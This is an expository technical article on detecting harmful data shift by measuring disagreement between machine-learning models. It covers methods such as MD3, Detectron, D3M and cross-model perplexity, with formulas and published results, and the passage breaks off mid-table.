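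MD3 responds to both rises and falls in uncertainty, because a harmful shift can cause either. In one artificial example, inputs from two tightly packed classes moved away from the boundary between them. The error rate rose by 41 percentage points while the share of uncertain inputs fell by 19, so an operator watching only for rising disagreement would have missed the shift.

Disagreement can miss a harmful shift. In another artificial example, all the features moved together, so the trees continued to agree. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, but the share of uncertain inputs didn't change. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such shifts rare in practice. The periodic checks in the spam study guarded against this kind of failure, but MD3 has no equivalent.

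After an MD3 alarm, the operator labels the next few hundred or few thousand inputs and retrains the model only if accuracy has dropped. On four datasets of spam, phishing and network intrusions, the ensemble version of MD3 raised 6 alarms, 2 of them false, while the input-based detector raised 12, 7 of them false. MD3's advantage was smaller on a long stream of forest-cover records, where it signalled 22 changes, compared with 25 for the input-based detector and 16 for a detector that had every label. On the phishing data, MD3 signalled one change, while the fully labelled detector signalled two.

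### Detectron: training models to disagree

MD3 records disagreement among models trained in advance. Detectron, the method introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023), instead trains new models to agree with the deployed model on old data and contradict it on new data. Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is trained in much the same way, but it yields a ceiling on the error rate, while Detectron is a yes-or-no test of whether the data have shifted in a way that affects the model's performance.

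The reasoning depends on whether the old data determine how a model should treat new inputs. If they do, a new model can't contradict the deployed one on those inputs without doing worse on the old ones. Otherwise, models that do equally well on the old data can disagree on the new inputs, and nothing in the old data shows which model is right.

Ginsberg and colleagues illustrated the first case with a network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. The network was almost equally accurate at every angle they tried between −5 and 85 degrees. Digits rotated by 30 degrees are new to this network, but the shift is harmless, so a good detector shouldn't flag it.

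For a batch of 50 new insurance claims, Detectron would work as follows:

1. Start from a copy of the deployed model and train it further with two aims: to give the right answers on old claims and to give different answers from the deployed model on the 50 new ones.
2. Stop if the copy's accuracy on held-out old claims falls by more than 5%.
3. Set aside the new claims on which the copy now disagrees with the deployed model, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Continue until there are five copies or no claims left.
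4. Compute the share of the 50 claims on which at least one copy disagrees with the deployed model.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with batches of 50 old claims that nobody used in training.
6. Raise an alarm if the share for the new claims is higher than about 95 of the 100 shares for old claims.

The balance between the two aims in the first step is important. If $P$ is the old data, $Q$ the new batch, $f$ the deployed model and $g$ the copy, training minimizes

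$$\sum_{(x,y)\in P} \ell(g(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x\in Q} \tilde{\ell}(g(x), f(x)), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{|Q|+1}.$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers on old data. The second penalizes agreement with the deployed model on new data, and is lowest when the copy spreads its probability evenly over all the other answers. Ginsberg and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that even 50 disagreements on new claims count for less than one right answer on an old claim. If a right answer is worth one point, a disagreement is worth 1/51 of a point.

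The comparison with old claims is necessary because training can always produce some disagreement. If the copies disagree with the deployed model on 35 of the 50 new claims, that would be alarming if they usually disagreed on about 20 of 50 old claims, but not if they usually disagreed on 35. With enough training, the copies disagree with the deployed model on nearly everything, old or new. In a test with 100 images, the gap in disagreement between new and familiar data peaked after about 50 rounds of training and then shrank.

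There is some evidence that Detectron finds inputs the deployed model gets wrong. On image data, the model's accuracy on undisputed inputs rose as Ginsberg and colleagues added more copies, so the copies tended to dispute inputs the model would misclassify. Training five copies took about two minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, 100 calibration rounds would take about three hours, but an operator could run them before deployment.

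### D3M: sampling alternative answers

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), the method by which Nguyen and colleagues sample alternative answers from a network's last layer, has three stages.

The network learns its task from labelled data, but its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each possible answer instead of a single score. The deployed model outputs the answer with the highest average probability over this range.

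*Calibration.* The operator takes a batch of $m$ familiar inputs that were not part of the training data. For each input, the program samples 5,000 alternative answers, which gives 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch. It then finds the set that differs most from the deployed model's answers:

$$\phi = \max_{k} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\}.$$

Here $\bar{y}_i$ is the deployed model's answer to input $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ is the answer in the $k$-th alternative set. The program repeats this for 1,000 batches and stores the value of $\phi$ from each.

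During deployment, the program computes $\phi$ in the same way for each batch of $m$ live inputs. It raises an alarm if the result reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the stored values. With $\alpha$ set at 10%, the result must be in the highest tenth.

This threshold sets the false alarm rate for data that haven't changed. If the insurer tested one batch a day at the 10% level, it should expect about three false alarms in a month with no change.

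Taking the maximum over 5,000 sets mostly measures the deployed model's own confidence, although it may look like a search for a dissenting model. If the model gives an answer with 80% probability, about 20% of the sampled answers will differ from it. The average disagreement rate therefore equals one minus the model's average confidence, at least with the standard sampling setting that Nguyen and colleagues used on most of their datasets. D3M therefore shares the weakness that Kirsch and Gal identified in disagreement between training runs, and it can miss confident errors.

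### What the guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealized version of D3M rarely raises alarms on harmless shifts and, under further conditions, usually catches harmful ones. The proofs apply to two-way decisions and assume that only the mix of inputs changes, so they don't cover the court decision on flood damage. The idealized version can search through every model of a given type that does well on the old data and find the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. The real D3M only samples alternative models, and some of those might not do well on the old data.

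The proofs also use an unusual definition of harm, under which a shift is harmful if some model that does well on old data disagrees with the deployed model more often on new data than on old. Ginsberg and colleagues use a similar definition. Suppose the insurer begins to receive claims for damaged solar panels and the deployed model gets them all right. Another model of the same type, equally accurate on old claims, gets half of them wrong. The two models now disagree more often, so the shift counts as harmful even though the deployed model makes no extra mistakes, and the guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover it.

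Nguyen and colleagues try to connect their definition to actual errors with an extra condition. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on how far the mix of inputs has changed, measured as the largest change in the share of inputs falling in any one group. Let $\epsilon$ be the tolerated error rate on old data. They argue that the deployed model's error rate really has risen if its disagreement with the other model has risen by at least

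$$2(\kappa + \epsilon).$$

No real shift can meet this condition. The inputs on which the two models disagree are a group, so their share can't rise by more than $\kappa$. The theory therefore doesn't show that an alarm means more errors. An alarm can suggest that the old data are no longer good evidence that the model's answers are correct. This is a weaker finding, though it may be reason enough for a hospital to investigate.

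Inferring that a shift is harmless because disagreement hasn't risen is sounder than inferring that it's harmful because disagreement has. Suppose one model of the given type matches the truth perfectly. If the deployed model's error rate rises, its disagreement with that perfect model must rise by the same amount. So if no good model disagrees with the deployed model more than it did before, the error rate hasn't risen.

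Even the idealized D3M checks this only indirectly, by comparing the largest disagreement it can find on new data with the largest it can find on old data. The largest disagreement can stay level or fall while disagreement with the perfect model grows. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is then only of the same order as the false alarm rate, no matter how many inputs the operator collects. They recommend making the deployed model more accurate from the start, which leaves less room for good models to disagree on old data.

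Ginsberg and colleagues prove less about Detectron. Their theorem shows that enough extra disagreement on unseen inputs implies some shift, but not that the shift is harmful. They also acknowledge that the result depends on the type of model. In an artificial example with a curved boundary between two classes, straight-line classifiers couldn't be made to disagree about new points, whether those points were near the old data or far from it. Classifiers with the right amount of curvature disagreed only about the distant points, and more flexible ones disagreed about both groups. So the same shift can set off an alarm for one type of model and not for another.

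### Detection from 10, 20 or 50 inputs

Both teams tested their methods on the same three shifts. In the first, models trained on data from heart patients in Cleveland and Hungary were tested on data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The second shift was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of pictures chosen to resemble it. The third was to Camelyon17 tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. All three shifts were harmful. For example, the networks Ginsberg and colleagues trained fell from 87% to 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% on Camelyon17.

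The table shows detection rates for the shifted batches. "Ordinary ensemble," a baseline that Ginsberg and colleagues tested, is the disagreement rate among copies of a network that differ only in random seed. The entropy version of Detectron measures how evenly the models' average prediction is spread over the possible answers, instead of counting disagreements. For D3M, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over ten training runs.

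| Data | Inputs | Ordinary ensemble | Detectron | Detectron (entropy) | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 24% | 45% | 38% ± 19 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0% | 57% | 88% | 25% ± 28 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 32% | 82% | 100% | 69% ± 33 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 37% | 35% | 40% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 40% | 54% | 56% | 45% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 74% | 83% | 92% | 74% ± 12 |
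| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 97% | 97% | 89% ± 20 |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 93% ± 5 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 13% | 96% | 100% | 99% ± 2 |

Training the copies to disagree made a large difference on Camelyon17, where ordinary disagreement caught the shift in only 13% of batches of 50 and Detectron caught it in 96%. The networks' accuracy had fallen by 12 points, so if their disagreement barely rose, the copies must have shared most of the extra errors. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10.1, where ordinary disagreement caught the shift in 74% of batches of 50 and Detectron in 83%.

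D3M's results varied widely between training runs, especially on heart disease. With batches of 20 patients, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so one hospital might get a fairly good monitor and another a useless one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and report that D3M is sensitive to its settings. With batches of 200 inputs, the detection rate rose to at least 99% on all three datasets.

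The comparison also favours D3M in some respects. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures they report match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. They also counted only the training runs in which D3M's false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, and left out Detectron's entropy version, which was usually the stronger one.

Because all three shifts were harmful, these results don't show how either method would respond to a harmless change like the insurer's new phone app. Nguyen and colleagues tested that separately for D3M, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a model on earlier patients to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to successive half-years from 2018 to 2021, a period that includes the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The model's performance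 hardly fell, so D3M should have raised few alarms. It did raise few, and it had a lower false alarm rate than the methods it was compared with.

The test of a harmful shift used a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and batches with a growing share of patients over 85. Within 14 days, 0.8% of the younger group died, compared with 7.8% of the older group. The model's performance fell sharply, and D3M and the other methods all detected the change, so the harmless shift is the more informative test of D3M. That result is encouraging, but it comes from a single shift in one collection of hospital data, and the comparison methods didn't include a disagreement rate between two separately built models.

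### Models that keep learning

Models that process a data stream often keep learning as new inputs arrive. *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles* (Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) tests whether disagreement is useful in this setting. It compares ensembles of small neural networks with ensembles of incremental decision trees on 12 artificial streams, each with 90,000 inputs and five changes. An incremental tree adds branches as evidence accumulates, without storing all the past data.

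Their detector splits each batch of new inputs into two consecutive windows. An ensemble of 100 models predicts an answer for every input, and the detector flips these answers. It then trains one copy of the ensemble on the flipped answers from the first window and a second copy on those from the second window. Within each copy, it measures how often every pair of models disagrees. It raises an alarm if a statistical test shows that the two sets of disagreement rates differ.

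Sá Neves and colleagues compared this method with five input-based detectors and six loss-based ones. The table shows the results for abrupt changes in two of the streams, Hyperplane and SEA, which are named after the programs that generate them. Delay is the average number of inputs between a change and its detection. For each group of detectors, the table gives the range of results.

| Detector | Hyperplane: delay | Hyperplane: false alarms | SEA: delay | SEA: false alarms |
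|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, small neural networks | 490 | 0 | 365 | 1 |
| Disagreement, incremental trees | 2,000 | 18 | 2,025 | 0 |
| Input-based (five detectors) | 64–1,893 | 40–190 | 86–1,085 | 0–190 |
| Loss-based (six detectors) | 57–1,209 | 0–8 | 71–486 | 0–8 |

With neural networks, disagreement gave far fewer false alarms on the Hyperplane stream than any input-based detector, though some of those reacted faster. The fastest detected changes after 64 inputs but raised 108 false alarms. But on the SEA stream, one input-based detector took 173 inputs and raised no false alarms, which was better than the neural networks on both measures. The study counts any alarm outside a set period after a real change as false, so its results don't show how the detectors respond to harmless shifts.

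Disagreement performed poorly on nearly all the streams when the models were incremental trees. Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to how the trees learn. A neural network can adjust all its weights when it trains on flipped answers, but an incremental tree mostly adds branches and rarely revises old ones. The flipped answers may therefore change the tree's predictions too little, or too erratically, for disagreement to be informative. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. The explanation also doesn't apply to every kind of tree. Detectron's results on heart disease came from boosted decision trees, which it trained from scratch for each test.

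Loss-based detectors did well partly because they received each label straight after the prediction. The insurer's labels arrive much later. At 5,000 claims a week, the 490 claims the disagreement test needs would arrive in less than a day, while a loss-based detector that needs only 57 labelled claims might have to wait months for the labels. The disagreement test doesn't use labels, but the ensembles in this study kept learning from them during the stream. That may be why disagreement could reveal a moving class boundary in the SEA streams, which it can't do with frozen models.

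### Constructed and ordinary disagreement

Every disagreement-based detector in these studies builds the models it compares. MD3 gives each tree different features, Detectron trains its copies to contradict the deployed model, D3M samples from the last layer, and Sá Neves and colleagues flip the answers. None of them compares models that separate teams built and deployed for the same job.

Detectron needs training data and D3M needs a special last layer, so a company that rents two language models from outside providers can use neither method. It can only record how often the models' answers differ.

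It also limits what the results imply for the insurer's two claims models. The closest comparison is the ordinary ensemble, which did fairly well on CIFAR-10.1 with 50 inputs and very badly on Camelyon17. Models from different developers probably share fewer errors than copies that differ only in random seed, so they might do better, but the experiments didn't test such models.

The insurer has far more data than the 10 to 50 inputs in those tests. On heart disease, Ginsberg and colleagues found that several simpler methods, including an ensemble of ordinary networks, matched Detectron once the sample reached 100 patients. But a larger sample makes harmless changes easier to detect too. With 5,000 claims a week, a rise in disagreement from 6% to 7% would be about three standard errors, whether the deployed model or the reference model was making the extra mistakes.

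## How is disagreement measured when the outputs are free text?

The insurer's two claims models choose between two answers, so counting how often they differ is easy. Language models usually write sentences. Suppose the insurer uses one to answer customers' questions and runs a second for comparison. A customer asks whether a burst pipe is covered. The first model writes "Yes, but you pay the first £250", and the second writes "Your policy covers burst pipes, less a £250 excess". The replies mean the same thing but share almost no words. If a program counted every difference in the text as a disagreement, the disagreement rate would be close to 100% every week and could hardly rise.

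Counting shared words is a weak measure of disagreement. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures how much a model's answers to a repeated prompt vary, partly by using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. According to the paper, such measures can count harmless paraphrase as change. They can also rate contradictory sentences as similar. "Your policy covers burst pipes" and "Your policy never covers burst pipes" have a similarity of 5/6.

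Two replies can also differ in meaning without either being wrong. One summary of a damage claim might stress the cause, for example, and another the repair cost. Asking for a score instead of prose doesn't remove this problem. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.85 for how positive a call sounded, but only 0.23 for the share of specific words such as names and dates, even though the prompt gave a rule for counting them. Analysts' forecasts weren't less accurate or more varied after calls on which the models differed more. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the models rather than from unclear texts.

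One model's answers to the same request vary too. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probability. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero makes the model pick the most likely token every time, but some variation remains. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that the probabilities can change slightly because a provider's server processes each request alongside other customers' requests and may send successive requests to different processors.

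### Comparing final answers, behaviour and meaning

The simplest remedy is to make both models end with a short answer in a fixed form, such as "covered" or "not covered", and compare only that. The ordinary disagreement rate then applies again, as does the reasoning that links it to error. However, this comparison ignores everything else in the reply, including a wrong figure for the insurance excess.

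If the output is a program, an operator can run it and compare results instead of text. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested language models on translating code from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, another database system. They tried a second model because it might cost less, and its result for one unit of code differed from the first model's. They read both translations and found that the first model's was wrong, although their system had accepted it. They conclude that disagreement is strong evidence that something is worth checking, while agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right.

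This single case gives no detection rate, but there were more such errors to find. In a later run, 25 of the 114 translations the system accepted were wrong or impossible to verify against a real Oracle database.

Grynets and colleagues also found that comparing outputs can mislead, because two empty outputs match perfectly. An empty translation scored higher than their real system on every headline measure they had published until then. The insurer's monitor could fail in the same way. If both models began to refuse questions, or a fault cut off both replies, the disagreement rate would drop. An operator should therefore count refusals and empty replies separately.

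For ordinary prose, a program can group answers by meaning. Semantic entropy uses such groups to measure one model's inconsistency. The model answers the same question several times, a separate language model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the program computes how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If the model answers seven times out of ten that the policy covers the pipe and three times that it doesn't, the entropy is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$. If all ten answers mean the same thing, it is zero. An operator could group two models' answers in the same way and count how often the answers fall into different groups.

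Another option is to ask a judge model whether two replies conflict. A judge can follow instructions about which differences matter, for example to ignore tone but not amounts of money. However, judges are noisy. In one test by Grynets and colleagues, a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items with the temperature at zero. Judging can also be expensive. For one set of 1,802 files, producing the translations cost about $1.20 and judging them cost about $3. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) notes that operators can in practice afford to judge only a small portion of their traffic. The no-knowledge alarms that Corrada-Emmanuel proposes could show that at least one of several judges is unreliable, but not which one.

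### Cross-model perplexity and entropy

Gorbett and Jana avoid comparing two texts. The deployed model writes an answer, and the reference model only scores it. Let $x$ be the request, $\hat{y}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{y}^{(T)}$ the tokens of the answer, and $p_v$ the reference model's probabilities. *Cross-model perplexity* is

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v\big(\hat{y}^{(t)} \mid x, \hat{y}^{(<t)}\big)\right),$$

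where $\hat{y}^{(<t)}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. It equals 1 if the reference model was certain of every token, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. If every token had a probability of 1/5, it would be 5.

*Cross-model entropy* measures how uncertain the reference model is at each position, whatever token the deployed model chose there:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v\big(w \mid x, \hat{y}^{(<t)}\big)\log p_v\big(w \mid x, \hat{y}^{(<t)}\big).$$

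The inner sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary.

Suppose the insurer's model reads a claim and outputs "fire", a single token, as the cause of damage. The reference model gives "flood" a probability of 98%, and "fire" and "wind" 1% each. The perplexity is $1/0.01 = 100$ and the entropy is about 0.11. On another claim, the reference model spreads its probability evenly over 100 words, including "fire". The perplexity is again 100, but the entropy is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. Perplexity is high in both cases, although the reference model favours a different answer in the first and favours none in the second.

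Entropy separates these two cases, but it isn't strictly a measure of disagreement. If the reference model had given "fire" 98% and "flood" 1%, the entropy would still be 0.11. For a one-token answer, cross-model entropy depends only on the question, so it measures the reference model's uncertainty regardless of the deployed model's answer.

Both scores average over the whole answer, which can hide disagreement about a single crucial word. If the reference model gives every token in a 100-token reply a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens is instead a mistaken "not" with a probability of 1%, the perplexity rises only to 1.16.

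### How well do the scores pick out wrong answers?

Gorbett and Jana tested seven small open models from five families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion), Gemma 3 (270 million), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). They used up to 2,000 questions from each of the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions with or without a passage to read) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). They limited answers to 5 tokens on MMLU, 8 on TriviaQA and 256 on GSM8K. Even the longest answers led to a number that a program could check, and they didn't test open-ended writing such as a letter to a customer.

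They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 1 means every wrong answer scores higher than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

The table shows the average AUROC over pairs of models in which the reference model was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the deployed one.

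| Score | Extra work per answer | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model's own entropy | None | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | One scoring pass | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | One scoring pass | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the reference model if the answer is correct | One scoring pass | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
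| Matching final answers | A full answer from the reference model | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers from the deployed model, then grouping | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Cross-model perplexity had its largest lead over the deployed model's own entropy on MMLU, where it had the higher AUROC for 12 of the 15 pairs tested. The largest gain came when Qwen-7B scored OLMo-7B's answers. OLMo's own entropy was almost no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503, while cross-model perplexity reached 0.896. The second model helped detect confident errors, which a single model's uncertainty can't reveal. On TriviaQA without a passage, however, the deployed model's own entropy did better than either cross-model score.

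Matching final answers worked better than both cross-model scores on all four tests, with by far the largest gap on GSM8K, probably because the reference model then has to solve the problem itself. When it only scores an answer, it reads the deployed model's working first, and a wrong total follows naturally from a wrong step. On eight of the pairs, scoring only the final number gave an average AUROC of 0.618, compared with 0.663 for scoring the whole solution. An operator who compares only a sample of the traffic can probably get full answers from the reference model, so matching is the better choice wherever a short final answer exists.

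The reference model was at least as accurate as the deployed model in every pair. An insurer would more likely deploy the best model it can afford and compare it with a cheaper one. This study didn't test that setup. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and reference models of the same size but from another family worked well. On TriviaQA with a passage, perplexity worked better when the reference model was much more accurate.

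### Scores that fell below chance

When Qwen-7B scored Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions that came with a passage, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42. Perplexity tended to be higher for Mistral's right answers than for its wrong ones. If the insurer tracked average perplexity for such a pair, the figure could fall as errors rose. Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 64% and 65%, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that they had the same gaps in knowledge.

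This explanation doesn't fit a second case, in which Qwen-7B scored OLMo-7B on the same questions. Perplexity again fell below chance, to 0.47, although Qwen was 13 points more accurate than OLMo. Matching the two models' final answers gave 0.85. If Qwen had shared most of OLMo's mistakes, matching would have failed too.

The wording of the answers is a more likely cause. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that a correct answer can have high perplexity just because its phrasing is unexpected, and OLMo's perplexity on its own answers also scored below chance. Cross-model entropy, which they consider less sensitive to phrasing, reached 0.84. An operator would need some labelled examples to find out that, for a particular pair of models and type of question, perplexity tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

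### Combining two kinds of inconsistency

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use both a model's inconsistency with itself and its differences from other models. Let $d(a,b)$ be the average difference in meaning between an answer from model $a$ and one from model $b$ to the same request. They calculate it from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Let $d(a,a)$ be the average difference between two answers drawn separately from model $a$. Then

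$$d(a,b) = \underbrace{d(a,a)}_{\text{self-disagreement}} + \underbrace{d(a,b) - d(a,a)}_{\text{excess over self-disagreement}}.$$

The researchers average $d(a,b)$ over several comparison models and call the result total uncertainty. It measures only how far the deployed model's answers are from the other models', although the researchers present it as a sum of two parts.

The experiments covered five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, with 100 prompts per task. Each comparison used ten answers from one model and two from each of the five, so both sets had the same number of answers. Across all tasks pooled together, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for self-disagreement alone. Disagreement between models helped most when a model's own answers were consistent. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, the wrong ones differed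 more from other models' answers than the right ones did.

The average gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, but much smaller on tasks with many valid answers or answer styles. On GSM8K, where models can write the same solution in different ways, comparing Llama with the other models lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues found that excess disagreement worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. On such tasks, right answers look alike and wrong ones differ. When each model succeeds on different questions, a right answer may differ from the others because they are wrong.

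They also tested the case that Gorbett and Jana left out. On TriviaQA, adding the smaller models' answers improved error detection even for the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, adding them raised the AUROC for two older commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### From single answers to a weekly series

A score that separates right from wrong answers only moderately well will move less than the error rate does. Suppose the insurer flags every request on which two models' final answers differ. If this flags a share $u$ of wrong answers and a share $v$ of right ones, and the error rate is $e$, the flagged share of all requests is

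$$v + (u - v)e.$$

For a yes-or-no flag like this, $u - v = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$. With the average AUROC of 0.756 from MMLU, a rise of 4 points in the error rate would raise the flagged share by only about 2 points. If the models usually differ on 30% of requests, a sample of 500 a week has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise would be too small to distinguish from sampling noise. With 5,000 requests, it would be about three standard errors. This assumes that $u$ and $v$ stay the same when the traffic changes. If unfamiliar but harmless requests make the models differ more often on right answers, the flagged share rises with no extra errors.

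The series also needs a baseline for each model's disagreement with itself. Suppose two copies of one model each answer "covered" to a borderline question 70% of the time and "not covered" 30% of the time. They will differ on $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of occasions, although they are the same model. An operator can remove this effect by subtracting the average self-disagreement of the two:

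$$d(a,b) - \frac{d(a,a) + d(b,b)}{2}.$$

For the two copies, this is $0.42 - 0.42 = 0$. Hamidieh and colleagues subtract only the deployed model's self-disagreement, which can give misleading results in a series. If the reference model always answers "covered", the two models differ 30% of the time, and subtracting the deployed model's 42% gives −12 points. Subtracting the average of the two models' self-disagreement rates, 42% and zero, gives 9 points. This second measure is half the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistical distance between two sets of samples. When answers are compared by exact match, its true value can't be negative.

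Measuring self-disagreement requires two answers from each model for every sampled request. The operator should compare these two answers only with each other. Hamidieh and colleagues' formula also compares each answer with itself, which halves the measured self-disagreement when there are only two answers.

The uncorrected rate is also worth keeping, because self-disagreement is a sign of error. In the tests by Hamidieh and colleagues, total uncertainty usually identified wrong answers better than the excess alone. If both the corrected and uncorrected rates rise, the models have diverged. If only the uncorrected rate rises, one or both models have become less consistent, perhaps because the temperature setting changed or requests became more ambiguous.

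Comparing a model with itself also checks the measuring procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies this test and finds that repeated readings of an unchanged model differ by no more than the estimated noise. When it finds no drift, it also reports how large a drift it could have missed.

### Keeping the reference model fixed

A disagreement rate can rise because the reference model changed. A provider may fine-tune the model, compress it to save money or alter its hidden instructions without changing the model's name. A routing error may also send requests to a badly configured server. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists all of these among the changes that can affect a hosted model's output.

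To measure how common such changes are, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year, so an operator who rents a reference model for a year should expect about one. No provider they asked confirmed the details of a change, though one said that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models that hosting companies run for customers. An operator who wants an open reference model to stay fixed therefore has to run a saved copy.

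Running a copy also provides the reference model's probability for every token that another model wrote, which cross-model perplexity requires. Only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned any probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. An operator who still prefers to rent could run Chauvin and colleagues' hourly test for about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, if the provider returns probabilities. Grynets and colleagues also record which model the provider says answered each request, which exposes silent substitutions.

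A fixed reference model goes out of date. For instance, it won't know about new policies. Solozobov notes that retraining a comparison model takes weeks to months. When the insurer replaces the reference model, running the old and new versions on the same requests for a while would show how much of the next jump in disagreement comes from the replacement.

### Reporting by type of request

Boustanifar and Mansouri's results show why one average over all traffic is hard to interpret. The same models may agree closely on one kind of question and hardly at all on another, so the average depends on what people ask. Suppose the insurer's two language models disagree on 6% of questions about cover and 40% of requests for advice. If requests for advice grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, the overall disagreement rate rises from 9.4% to 12.8%, although neither model has changed and neither type of request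 has become harder. If the two types were tracked separately, both rates would stay flat.

Permanent differences between models matter less when tracking disagreement over time. In the earnings calls, about a third of the variation in scores came from some models consistently scoring higher than others. This would affect every week equally, so it wouldn't look like a change. About another third came from models reacting differently to particular texts, and that part can change when the texts do.

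*Entropy Sentinel* estimates accuracy separately for different slices of traffic, but it uses a single model's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between models. On chat conversations, its estimates closely tracked a judge's scores for only four of the nine models tested. An operator therefore can't assume a signal that works for one model will work for its replacement.

### Tests over time

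Gorbett and Jana predict errors on fixed sets of questions, as do Hamidieh and colleagues. Neither group tests whether disagreement rises when a model's error rate does. No published study appears to have tracked disagreement between two language models on live requests and compared it with a known rise in errors.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) monitors text over time. One of its three datasets comes from a deployed clinical AI scribe, a tool that drafts medical notes. Monitors that learned what to look for detected shifts sooner than fixed monitors with the same false alarm rate. However, they tracked changes in the text itself rather than disagreement between models, and such changes may be harmless.

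A simulation in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* is closer to the proposal. It uses a second language model's answers as provisional labels, but still needs a small number of human labels to correct them. From step 200 of the simulated stream, the researchers added harder prompts that the deployed model couldn't answer correctly. Its true error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came about 220 steps later, at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the baseline method. More accurate second models gave earlier alarms.

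## When are models wrong together, so that disagreement stays low?

Suppose the insurer's two models each get 5% of claims wrong one month and 20% the next. Their disagreement rate can still fall, because two models that make the same mistake agree with each other.

The error correlation, $r$, measures how far the two models' mistakes coincide. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same claims. For two models with the same error rate $p$,

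$$r = \frac{S - p^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $S$ is the share of claims that both get wrong and $p^2$ is what that share would be if the errors were independent. Rearranging gives $S = p^2 + rp(1-p)$. On a two-way decision, the models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$D = 2p - 2S = 2p(1-p)(1-r).$$

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 5% | 20% |
| Error correlation | 0.2 | 0.8 |
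| Both models wrong | 1.2% | 16.8% |
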